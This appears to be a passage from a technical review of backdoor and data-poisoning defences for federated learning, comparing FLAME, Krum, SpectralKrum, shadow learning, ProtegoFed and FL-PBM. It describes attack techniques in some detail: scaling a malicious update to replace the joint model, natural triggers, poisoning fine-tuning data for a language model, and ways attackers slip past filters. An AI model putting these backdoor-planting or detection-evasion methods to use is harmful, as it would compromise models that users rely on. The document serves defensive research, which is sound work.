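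$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = \theta^{k}_{t+1}-\theta_t$$

Here *θ*ₜ is the joint model at the start of round *t*, *S*ₜ is the set of selected clients, *δ*ₖ is the update from client *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of training examples on client *k*, and *n* is the total across the selected clients.

A client's update combines many per-example gradients into a single vector. For example, a client with 500 examples that makes two passes in batches of 50 takes 20 steps and computes 1,000 per-example gradients. The server can't recover the individual gradients from the vector. It also can't count the client's examples, so it has to trust the *n*ₖ that the client reports.

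### What secure aggregation hides

An update can still reveal private information. McMahan and colleagues point out that for some simple text models, the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words the user has typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol designed to prevent this by letting the server see only the sum of the updates.

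Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, for every parameter. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the clients' values. The table shows this for one parameter and three clients, where A and B share the mask 5, A and C share 9, and B and C share 2.

| Client | True value | Masks | Value sent to the server |
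|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5, +9 | 18 |
| B | 7 | −5, +2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | −9, −2 | −10 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The real protocol draws masks from a large range and lets totals wrap around, like hours on a clock, so that each masked value looks random. Phones often lose their connection during a round, which would leave some masks uncancelled. Clients therefore share pieces of the secrets that generate their masks with one another, and if enough clients remain, they can help the server remove the leftover masks. With about 1,000 clients and a million 16-bit numbers per update, the protocol requires 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates unprotected.

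*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, reports that secure aggregation is practical for at most hundreds of clients at a time. For larger rounds, the system splits the clients into groups, runs the protocol within each group and adds up the group sums without secure aggregation. The server could compare the group sums, but any poisoned update would be combined with the other updates in its group.

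Not every federated system uses secure aggregation. Google uses it for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature, where even the metrics on local training pass through it, as Google Research's *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* explains. But Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* says the older protocols didn't spread widely because phones had to stay online for several rounds of messages. In Flower, a framework for building federated systems, the developer has to add secure aggregation. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* notes that without it, the server sees the clients' models directly.

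### What the methods need

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) wrote of the existing backdoor defences, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, that "None can be applied to federated learning". They reasoned that these defences inspect either the training data or the resulting model, while federated learning keeps users' data and local models confidential. Gradient shaping, a later method, also needs something the server doesn't have.

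| What the method needs | Which methods need it | Server without secure aggregation | Server with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The representation and label of every example | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | No, only one update per client | No, only the sum of the updates |
| The gradient of every example at every step | Gradient shaping | No, only the total effect of each client's training | No, only the combined effect of all clients' training |
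| Control of training | All three | Can give instructions but can't check that clients follow them | Can give instructions but can't check that clients follow them |
| The ability to remove chosen examples and retrain | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | No | No |

The server has the joint model, so it can compute representations for any images it holds. But the poisoned images are on the clients, and the server can't recreate them without knowing the trigger.

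The server also receives updates too late to apply gradient shaping to individual examples. DP-SGD has to shorten each example's gradient before adding it to the others, and in federated learning the client does that addition. A server that receives individual updates can shorten a whole update, but this limits the influence of a client rather than of an example. With secure aggregation it can't do even that, because it can't measure the length of any single update.

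### One poisoned client among a hundred

Suppose 100 clients each hold 500 images labelled "speed limit", and 300 of the images on one client are stop signs with stickers. If a defender could pool all the images, 300 out of 50,000 would be poisoned, so ε would be 0.6%. The spectral condition would then ask for a gap of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{6}{0.006}} \approx 32\sigma$$

which is about three times the gap for 5% poison.

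Since nobody can pool the images, each client might search its own for poison. A client has its images, their labels and the joint model, so it can compute every representation the two detectors need. But both detectors are designed for classes in which poison is a minority, and inside the affected client ε is 60%.

Even if k-means perfectly separates the client's 300 stickered stop signs from its 200 genuine speed-limit signs, a rule that treats the smaller cluster as poisoned will delete the genuine images and keep all the poisoned ones. A size test with the 35% cutoff would flag nothing, because the smaller cluster holds 40% of the class.

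Exclusionary reclassification doesn't depend on which cluster is smaller, and it should catch the stickered stop signs. But if the client removed the genuine speed-limit signs to test them, a new model trained without them would have learned "speed limit" only from stickered stop signs. It might well assign the genuine signs to some other class, and the test would flag them as poisoned too. The client would also have to train these models on its own data alone, which is usually a small part of the federation's data.

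The spectral condition doesn't apply inside this client, because its proof holds only when ε is below one half. When ε is 60%, no gap is wide enough to satisfy the condition, and the clean images get the higher outlier scores.

Setting a cautious limit on the assumed amount of poison wouldn't help. Suppose every client assumes that at most 50 of its speed-limit images are poisoned and removes the 75 with the highest scores. If the gap is wide, the affected client would remove only clean images, raising its poisoned share from 60% to 71%. The other 99 clients have no poison to remove, so the federation would discard 7,500 clean images and no poisoned ones.

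### Honest clients that look like outliers

Filtering whole clients instead of examples avoids some of these problems, because one bad client in 100 is clearly a minority. Averaging could also make the poison much easier to find if each client sent the server the average representation of its speed-limit images. Clients don't send these averages in federated averaging, but Wang and colleagues include one such average per client among the things a federated server might obtain.

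If all clients drew their images from the same pool, averages over 500 images would barely vary, with a standard deviation of σ/√500, or about 0.045σ. The poisoned client's average would lie 60% of the way from the clean centre to the poisoned one. For one outlier in 100, the spectral condition asks for 24.5 standard deviations, so the gap between clean and poisoned images would have to be only

$$\frac{24.5 \times 0.045\sigma}{0.6} \approx 1.8\sigma$$

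compared with 32σ for the pooled images. (This is a rough guide, since 100 clients are far too few for the finite-sample version of the theorem.)

But clients don't draw their data from the same pool. McMahan and colleagues treat this as a defining feature of federated learning, because each person's data reflect how that person uses the device, and some people use it far more than others. A car in northern Sweden photographs different signs from a car in Arizona, and the Swedish signs often have snow on them. If these differences gave the clients' averages a standard deviation of 0.5σ, the required gap would rise from 1.8σ to about 20σ, and the Swedish car might well be the most extreme outlier.

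Honest clients can also send models that look broken. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images unevenly among 100 simulated clients and trained for 10,000 rounds, until the joint model was 91% accurate. Over the next 100 rounds, 28 clients returned a model with 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes, at least once, though none did so every time. A server that rejected all such updates would have produced a poor joint model, because the model needs the training signal from those clients' unusual mixes of images.

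Researchers disagree about how much honest updates resemble one another. Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, expect them to have similar lengths and directions, because honest clients have the same goal and roughly similar data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their clients' updates were almost at right angles to one another.

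The stage of training probably explains part of the difference. Early on, all clients are teaching the model the same common patterns, so their updates should be largely similar. Later, each update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data, and the updates tend to cancel out. Mi and colleagues study an attack at this later stage, and their formula for it assumes that honest updates add up to almost nothing, which means those updates can't all point the same way. They recognise that the length and direction of a whole update are crude measures, and they compare small pieces of updates instead.

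Attackers can take advantage of this variety. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) plots the changes that malicious and honest clients made to the model's representations. The two sets of changes overlapped, so a clustering method has little basis for telling them apart.

### Poisoned data or a malicious client?

The client with 300 stickered stop signs might be honest. Its owner may have saved doctored photographs from the web, and the training software used them as the server instructed. But a client can also be malicious. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a smartphone with malware in its training software, which lets the attacker control the phone's data, its training settings and the update it sends, and change tactics from one round to the next.

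Honest clients with poisoned data and malicious clients call for different defences. If the server tells clients to train with DP-SGD, an honest client will clip the gradients of its poisoned images along with all the others, although this may not help much when most images in a class are poisoned. A malicious client can skip the clipping and the noise, and can report a false average representation if the server asks for one. In the tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that limited the length of updates, the server told every client the limit. The attacker trained without clipping and then scaled the finished update to fit just within it.

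Without such a limit, a malicious client can take over the joint model in one round. In the main experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, each update was multiplied by 1/100 before the server added it to the joint model. An attacker who wanted to replace the joint model with a backdoored model *X* therefore multiplied the update by 100:

$$\theta_{t+1} \approx \theta_t + \frac{1}{100}\cdot 100\,(X-\theta_t) = X$$

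The approximation works best late in training, when the honest updates nearly cancel. An attacker who doesn't know the factor of 100 in advance can find it by raising the scale each round and checking how well the backdoor works.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this with triggers that occur naturally, such as racing stripes on a car, which made the model label the car "bird". One malicious client, selected in a single round, raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. One client that trained on poisoned data but didn't scale its update had no effect in a single round. This second client is much closer to an honest client with bad data.

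When the attacker controlled more clients over 100 rounds, the backdoor worked as well on CIFAR-10 with 1% of clients sending scaled updates as with 20% using poisoned data alone. In a next-word prediction task with about 80,000 clients, 8 malicious ones were enough for the backdoor to work half the time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say in one place that poisoned data alone would require 400 clients, and in another that it would require 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000. By either figure, the malicious clients were at least 50 times as effective as clients using only poisoned data.

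These experiments, in which poisoned data on honest clients appeared almost harmless, lasted only 100 rounds. Wang and colleagues trained for 12,000 rounds on handwritten characters. In each round, 3% of the participating clients had poisoned data but otherwise followed the protocol. By the end, the attack success rate was close to 100% against every existing defence they tested. Poisoned data take longer to have an effect than a malicious client does, but continuous training allows enough time.

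Secure aggregation hides the updates of malicious clients as well as honest ones. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't check whether an update is reasonable. They expect the server to notice an obviously malformed sum, but a client that merely doubled its values would be hard to catch. Clients could in principle prove cryptographically that their values lie in an allowed range, but in 2017 even one such proof would have required more resources than the whole protocol.

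Another kind of check uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that run code in isolation so that even the device's owner can't tamper with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that such hardware on the clients could enforce correct training. *FLATEE* (Mondal, More and colleagues, 2021) describes a federated system built around this hardware and reports that it can handle malicious parties but doesn't by itself solve data poisoning. The hardware can guarantee that a phone trained correctly on its photographs, but it can't detect whether someone stuck Post-it notes on the signs in them.

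### Training never stops

Activation clustering and spectral signatures work only once a model has learned the trigger. In centralised training, the defender can then repair or replace the model before anyone uses it. Clients keep updating a federated model for as long as it is deployed. It may already be in use while it trains, so a model that has learned the trigger well enough to reveal the poisoned data may already be on people's phones.

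The server would also struggle to repeat the training without the poisoned examples. Clients take part only when they are charging and on a free wireless connection, and users keep adding and deleting data, so the clients and examples from earlier rounds may no longer be available. McMahan and colleagues see no reason to keep updates once the server has applied them, and privacy is a good reason to discard them. Even if the server kept them, it couldn't undo a bad one just by subtracting it, because every later client started from a model that already contained it.

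Continuous training also gives an attacker repeated chances. A malicious client that misses one round may be selected in another, and a backdoor planted later is more likely to persist. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared from the joint model, while those planted as the model neared its final accuracy tended to last a long time.

A filter that works well in a single round can still fail over thousands, because some poisoned updates get past it in each round and their effects build up in the joint model. Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage. With a fixed dataset, a defender can stop training before the filter fails. Stopping is harder when the data change, because the model has to keep learning, for example to recognise new road signs.

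### What has changed since 2018

Bagdasaryan and colleagues were right that a federated server cannot run these methods in their original form, and this is true even without secure aggregation. A server that receives every update separately still has no representations of the clients' examples and no per-example gradients.

They also argued that the server can't look for anomalies in the updates. That argument depends on secure aggregation, which many systems don't use. Wang and colleagues, Mi and colleagues and Obioma and colleagues all assume that the server receives each update separately. The server in *Defending the Edge* also has 64 images of its own, which it can run through each client's model to compare the resulting representations. Such a server can apply the ideas behind activation clustering and spectral signatures to clients instead of examples, but it then has to cope with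 honest clients whose data are unusual.

Clients can also filter their own data before computing an update, which keeps the data private and works with secure aggregation. This suits an honest client with plenty of data and only a little poison, but it does not protect against a malicious client.

Trusted hardware on the server could change this more fundamentally. Daly and colleagues propose defining federated learning by its privacy principles instead of a rigid rule about how the system must work, and they see this hardware as promising. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a production system in which such hardware runs arbitrary Python programs, including ones that train models.

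If such a program can process the clients' examples, it could in principle also compute their representations, cluster them and retrain without the suspicious ones, without showing any examples to the company that runs the server. It could pool the examples from all 100 clients, so the poisoned share would be 0.6% instead of 60%. But nobody could look through a suspicious cluster and notice that every stop sign in it has a sticker, so the program would have to rely on automatic tests to tell poison from unusual but genuine data.

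## How have the three ideas been adapted to federated learning, and with what results?

A federated server that receives each client's update separately can look for unusual updates, much as activation clustering and spectral signatures detect unusual training examples. Other defences require clients to send a little more information, limit how much any client can change the joint model, or have clients clean their own data. Some target malicious clients, and others are for honest clients with poisoned data.

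### Comparing whole updates

FLAME (2022) is a federated defence that closely resembles activation clustering. The server measures the angles between the client updates, groups them with HDBSCAN and drops the outliers. It then clips the remaining updates and adds noise. (DeepSight, from the same year, also inspects the clients' models for signs of a backdoor.) According to *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each step of FLAME deals with a different attack. Clustering catches updates that point in an unusual direction, clipping limits long updates, and noise masks the influence of a small number of attackers. This leaves FLAME vulnerable to many malicious clients sending short updates, and the paper cites a test in which nine malicious clients out of 20 defeated it.

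Krum, an older method, is designed for at most *f* malicious clients out of *n*. The server adds up the distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and applies only the update with the smallest total. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with small totals.

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, combine Krum with a spectral filter that turns the idea behind spectral signatures around. Tran and colleagues treat the direction of greatest variation as a sign of poison. SpectralKrum treats the main directions in which the joint model has moved in the past as a sign of honest training, and distrusts updates that leave them. The server stores the last 50 combined updates and computes their main directions, which form the columns of a matrix *U*. The part of a new update δ that lies outside those directions has length

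$$\rho(\delta) = \lVert \delta - UU^{\top}\delta \rVert$$

The server represents each update by its position along the main directions and uses Krum to select the updates that lie closest together. It then drops any selected update whose ρ is above the 98th percentile of the stored updates' values, and averages the rest.

The printed settings are inconsistent. They specify 50 directions, but the method also trims the stored updates from 50 to 40, and 40 updates can span at most 40 directions. In that case the server is supposed to use a simple median. The results differ from those of the median, so the experiments probably used fewer than 50 directions.

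Tripathi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, many of which had images from only a few classes. Ten clients took part in each round, and two of them were malicious. The table shows the joint model's accuracy, averaged over all of training. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging.

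| How the server combines updates | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy during a backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 55.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.7% |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 47.2% |
| Krum | 26.8% | 27.8% |

Backdoors barely affect accuracy, so these figures can't show which method stopped the attack. Tripathi and colleagues give no attack success rates, but they say that most such defences, including their own, weaken backdoors without removing them. A client that trains on stop signs with stickers on them sends an update that looks like one from an honest client with slightly different data. SpectralKrum did better against attacks that push the model in unusual directions.

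### What a client's average reveals

Shadow learning, from Wang and colleagues, uses averages of representations instead of judging the updates. It assumes that an attacker can put any data on a client but that the client otherwise follows the protocol, so it doesn't defend against clients that send false information.

Each client averages the representations of its images in the target class, say "speed limit", and sends the result to the server. If a fraction *q* of those images is poisoned, the average is roughly

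$$\bar h \approx \mu_{\text{clean}} + q\,\Delta$$

where μ<sub>clean</sub> is the centre of the clean images and Δ is the vector from there to the centre of the poisoned ones.

A client whose speed-limit signs are mostly poisoned stands out. But the average doesn't show which images caused the shift, or whether they are poisoned or merely unusual. Five poisoned images among 500 move a client's average by only 1% of the gap between the clean and poisoned averages, which is easily lost in ordinary variation. If every client has the same share of poisoned images, all the averages shift together and no client stands out.

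The server whitens and scores the averages as in SPECTRE, then drops 1.5 times as many clients as it estimates could be affected. Some poison still gets through in every round, so Wang and colleagues also stop training early, before the model has learned the backdoor. Early stopping works only if little poison remains. With 3% of clients affected, a model trained to recognise handwritten digits reached 99% accuracy while the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. With 25% affected, the model learned the backdoor before it learned to recognise the digits.

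A model that stops training can't keep up with new data, so the server maintains two models. The backbone model trains continuously on updates from all clients and will learn the backdoor. The shadow model starts from scratch, trains only on updates from clients that pass the filter, and stops once its accuracy on the target class levels off. The server trains a new shadow model whenever the target class changes noticeably.

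The backbone classifies every new image first. If it predicts "speed limit", the shadow model classifies the image again, and that second result is final. The backbone mistakes a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign, but the shadow model should still classify it as a stop sign. Images that the backbone assigns to other classes never reach the shadow model, so its weaker training doesn't affect their classification.

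Wang and colleagues compared this with other defences over 1,200 rounds, with similar data on every client. The table shows attack success when 15% or 45% of the clients in each round were affected.

| Defence | Digits, 15% | Digits, 45% | CIFAR-10, 15% | CIFAR-10, 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | 100% | 100% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| FLAME | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
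| SPECTRE on client averages | 99.0% | 100% | 75.8% | 90.9% |
| Shadow learning | 0.7% | 5.0% | 1.4% | 18.7% |

Accuracy on the digits stayed above 99.5%. The defence worked less well on CIFAR-10, where the model takes longer to learn the ordinary task and the backdoor has more time to develop. The filter also discards many honest clients when the server allows for a high proportion of malicious ones. At 45%, it drops 67.5% of all clients, including at least two fifths of the honest ones, though the backbone still learns from the discarded clients.

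These tests assume that the server knows the target class. If it doesn't, it can train a shadow model for each candidate class for 50 rounds and keep the 20% of classes in which the suspicious clients stand out most. With 30% of clients affected, the classes kept always included the target digit when the server could rule out at least one of the ten digits. The method was somewhat less reliable when the server couldn't rule any out.

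How well the defence works depends heavily on what the clients average. Wang and colleagues repeated the digits test with clients whose data differed, 15% of them affected. The attack succeeded 3.1% of the time when clients averaged only the target class, but 57.2% of the time when they sent one average over all their images. If a tenth of a client's images are in the target class, averaging over all the images makes the shift from the poison ten times smaller, while the differences between honest clients remain. When clients sent the representation of each target-class image separately, the attack succeeded 1.1% of the time, but this revealed more about each client's data.

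### Limiting a client instead of an example

The server can also apply the idea behind gradient shaping to clients by shortening any client update that is longer than a limit *C*. When *n* clients have equal weight, each can move the joint model by at most *C*/*n* in one round, however much poisoned data it has. DP-SGD clips the gradient of each example, so 300 stickered stop signs each have their own limit. With client-level clipping, 300 stickered signs on one client share a single limit, but the same signs spread over 300 clients can influence 300 updates, each of normal length. Clipping a long update also weakens what the client learned from its clean images, because they contribute to the same update.

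Unlike DP-SGD on the clients, clipping on the server also works on clients that refuse to cooperate.

Adding noise to the combined updates can hide what is left of a single client's contribution. With enough noise, the server can give a differential privacy guarantee that covers whole clients, however many images each has. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of malicious clients grows, just as a guarantee for individual examples does as the number of poisoned examples grows. Sun and colleagues suggested in 2019 that clipping and noise could protect federated models, but the combination gave almost no protection in the long runs described above.

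A rough calculation shows one reason why. Suppose eight of 20 clients are malicious and every update has the maximum allowed length, *C*. Eight updates pointing the same way add up to a vector of length 8*C*. If the twelve honest updates are at right angles to one another, which is close to what Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed, their sum has length √12 × *C*, or only about 3.5*C*. Lowering *C* shrinks both totals by the same factor, so the attackers keep their advantage.

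Fenaux and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-10, and the backdoor succeeded at every limit they tried. A lower limit delayed the backdoor but reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

Fenaux and colleagues propose combining two defences, each meant to stop attacks that the other misses. A filter such as Krum is good at catching malicious updates that lie far from the honest ones. Updates that lie close to the honest ones get past it, but they should plant only a weak backdoor, which the server can remove afterwards by fine-tuning the joint model on clean data. An attack can then succeed only if its updates are close enough to the honest ones to pass the filter but far enough from them to plant a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues claim that with the right settings the combination must stop any attack, but they don't show that no updates meet both conditions,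 so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

In these experiments, 20 clients had equal random shares of CIFAR-10. The attackers knew the defence and the honest clients' updates. The server had 2,000 clean images, equal to 4% of the training data. The table shows the results for a patch trigger.

| Malicious clients | Attack success with Krum, before fine-tuning | Attack success with Krum, after fine-tuning | Accuracy with Krum, after fine-tuning | Attack success with clipping, after fine-tuning | Accuracy with clipping, after fine-tuning |
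|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 11.7% | 76.2% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 10.9% | 75.1% | 40.3% | 84.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 19.1% | 74.9% | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 36.3% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |

Krum relies on malicious updates lying far from honest ones. That assumption failed against such a well-informed attacker, who needed only one malicious client. Fine-tuning alone stopped only one of the eight attacks in the full experiment, which also included a second kind of trigger. Combining it with Krum stopped all eight, but Fenaux and colleagues count an attack as stopped if it succeeds less than half the time. A car that misread more than a third of stickered stop signs, as in the last row, would not be safe.

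The fine-tuning comes after the federated training, and until then the backdoor works almost every time. This is a further problem when training never ends, because a server that sends each new version of the model to users' phones would have to clean every version first.

### Clients that clean their own data

The defences described so far only work if a minority of clients are affected. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where every client has poisoned data. In its scenario, several organisations jointly fine-tune a language model on data from their own users. The organisations and the server are honest, but some of the users aren't.

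Comparing updates helps little here because no client stands out. In one test, 25 clients each had 10% poison, and the backdoor worked 98% of the time without a defence, 97% with Krum and 98% with FreqFed, another filter for client updates. Having each client run a detector on its own data helped only partly. GraCeFul, which clusters gradients, caught at least 88.5% of the poison in tests on pooled data, but between 47% and 79% when ten clients each ran it separately. Some clients had too few examples to form clear clusters.

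ProtegoFed lets the clients help one another without exchanging examples. They fine-tune with LoRA, an economical technique that leaves the original parameters alone and learns a correction to them, the product of two small matrices *A* and *B*. Before training starts, each client computes the gradient of every example for the *B* matrix in the last layer, which has 16,384 entries in a model with 7 billion parameters. (The *A* matrix would be no use at this point. *B* starts at zero, which makes the gradient for *A* zero whatever the example.)

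The client then converts each gradient into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, as in image compression. Zhao and colleagues consider this important because neural networks tend to learn backdoors through low frequencies. But the version they describe keeps all the frequencies and is mathematically a rotation, so the distances and angles between the gradients stay the same. The clustering should work about as well without the transform.

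Next the client compresses the gradients to two dimensions and clusters them with two algorithms. It keeps the result with the better silhouette score, or treats everything as clean if the scores are too low. It sends the server the average gradient of its largest cluster. The server clusters these averages and sends the centre of the largest cluster back to every client. Each client adds this centre to its own data, clusters again, and keeps only the examples that land in the same cluster as the centre.

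The other clients' data therefore determine which cluster counts as clean, which helps a client whose own data are mostly poisoned.

The main test covered four question-answering datasets and four attacks, with 10% of the data poisoned on each of 25 clients. ProtegoFed caught 92–100% of the poison, and none of the attacks worked afterwards. When the share of poison varied between clients and exceeded half on some, it still caught 99.4% on average. Without the server's help, clients caught only about half of the poison.

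In the most extreme test, attackers poisoned 70% of the data on each of 60% of the clients. ProtegoFed caught 98.8% of the poison, compared with 11.1% without the server's help. This worked because two attackers, with different triggers and target outputs, each poisoned 30% of the clients, so the mostly clean clients were the largest group at 40%. If a single attacker had poisoned all 60%, those clients would presumably have formed the largest group, and the server would have sent out the centre of the poisoned data.

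ProtegoFed also relies on poisoned examples having similar gradients. In one test where they were less alike, it caught only 62% of them, but that attack worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence. In the main tests, every attack taught the model to add the same long phrase with a link, much like the attacks used to test GradSentry. The shared phrase alone would make the gradients similar, so poisoned examples with short or varied answers might be harder to find.

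Zhao and colleagues also tested ProtegoFed with up to 40% of the clients sending false averages, and the honest clients still found at least 99% of their own poisoned data. But a malicious client can ignore the filter and send a backdoored update, so Zhao and colleagues suggest combining ProtegoFed with a server-side filter such as FreqFed.

*FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted hardware instead, so that even a malicious client has to filter its data. For each class of images, the client reduces the raw pixels to a few principal components and fits a mixture of two bell curves to them. It treats the larger group as clean and deletes the smaller one. It then estimates where the trigger was in the deleted images and blurs that area in the remaining images that most resemble the deleted ones.

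The client also adds a harmless pattern to the images before looking for groups, and removes it afterwards. Wehbi and colleagues say this helps reveal irregularities, but they don't test the method without the pattern.

The tests of FL-PBM used images of German and Belgian traffic signs, with a half-transparent triangle in the corner as the trigger. In each round, 30% of the participating clients were malicious and had poisoned 30% to 70% of their images in a source class. After 200 rounds, the attack succeeded at most about 5% of the time with FL-PBM, compared with more than 90% in most tests without a defence.

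This works on raw pixels, although they gave poor results in the original tests of both activation clustering and spectral signatures. The amount of poison probably explains part of the difference. In the tests with evenly divided German signs, each client had 150 images per class, so relabelling 45 to 105 images from one source class would leave 23–41% of the target class poisoned. Chen and colleagues had also found raw pixels far more useful at 33% poison than at 10%.

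FL-PBM accepts a split only if the silhouette score is above 0.9. The poisoned classes in the 2018 tests of activation clustering scored at most 0.33, though those scores were calculated on network activations, not pixels. A small amount of poison might well score below the threshold, and the client would then presumably train on it. Wehbi and colleagues did not test small amounts of poison or an attacker who adapts to the defence.

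They also assume the trusted hardware and didn't build or measure it. The hardware would have to run the training as well as the filter, because if the client trained the model outside the protected area, an attacker could filter one set of images and train on another. It would also have to prove to the server that the update came from the filtered data.

### What the defences trust, and what they cost

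| Defence | Threat it addresses | What the server needs to see | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, Krum, SpectralKrum | Malicious clients | Each client's update | Honest updates are in the majority and resemble one another |
| Shadow learning | Poisoned data on a minority of clients | Each update, plus an average representation and an accuracy figure | Clients compute and report these honestly |
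| Clipping and noise | Malicious clients, and poisoned data on a few clients | Each update, or proof of its length | Few clients push in the same direction |
| Krum with fine-tuning | Malicious clients | Each client's update | The server has clean data |
| ProtegoFed | Poisoned data on any number of honest clients | An average gradient from each client | Clients with mostly clean data form the largest group |
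| FL-PBM | Malicious clients that can only poison their data | Nothing beyond the usual updates | The hardware is secure, and poison is a minority in each class |

Most of these defences require giving up secure aggregation, because the server has to examine each update. Clipping may be an exception, since Fenaux and colleagues say that clients can now efficiently prove that an update is within the limit without revealing the update. ProtegoFed could hide the updates, but the server would still need to see the average gradients to compare them.

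Averages protect privacy only if they cover enough examples. In an experiment with changing data, Wang and colleagues left each client with a single image for four of the ten digits. An average over one image is the representation of that image. A server that doesn't know the target class would have to request an average for every candidate class, including those with only one image.

Most of the filters disadvantage honest clients with unusual data. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, SpectralKrum was 13 percentage points less accurate than the geometric median even without an attack, and Krum was 31 points less accurate. Krum uses only one of the ten updates in each round, although each client may have examples of only a few of the ten classes. Fenaux and colleagues gave their clients similar data, which suits Krum, but in the table above Krum was still 8 to 9 points less accurate than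 clipping. With 500 clean images for fine-tuning instead of 2,000, the accuracy of the Krum combination fell to between 57% and 64%.

Filtering individual examples wastes less data, since a client can drop its poisoned examples and keep the rest. On clean data, ProtegoFed lowered accuracy by less than one point. It was less precise when the poison was unevenly spread. Judging by its scores on one dataset, roughly half of the examples it removed were clean. In each test, all the clients' questions came from the same dataset, so the results don't show what would happen to a hospital that joined a group of law firms. The hospital's clean examples might lie far from the centre the server sends back, and the filter could then keep the wrong cluster.

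FL-PBM ended with 93–97% accuracy when clients had similar data and 86–90% when they didn't. The filter may not have caused the difference, because a model trained on uneven data without any defence also reached only about 90% in one of the tests.

The defences differ widely in how much computation and memory they need. SpectralKrum took 1.3 seconds per round to combine the updates, compared with 0.08 seconds for the geometric median and 0.008 for Multi-Krum. That is tolerable for a network with about 10,000 parameters, but the server has to store 50 past updates, which would take up about 200 gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters at four bytes per number. Shadow learning requires clients to train a second model for part of the time, or several if the target class is unknown. ProtegoFed needed about 13 seconds once, before training began, or around 1% of the total training time.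 Clients that join later can use the existing centre to filter their data on arrival.
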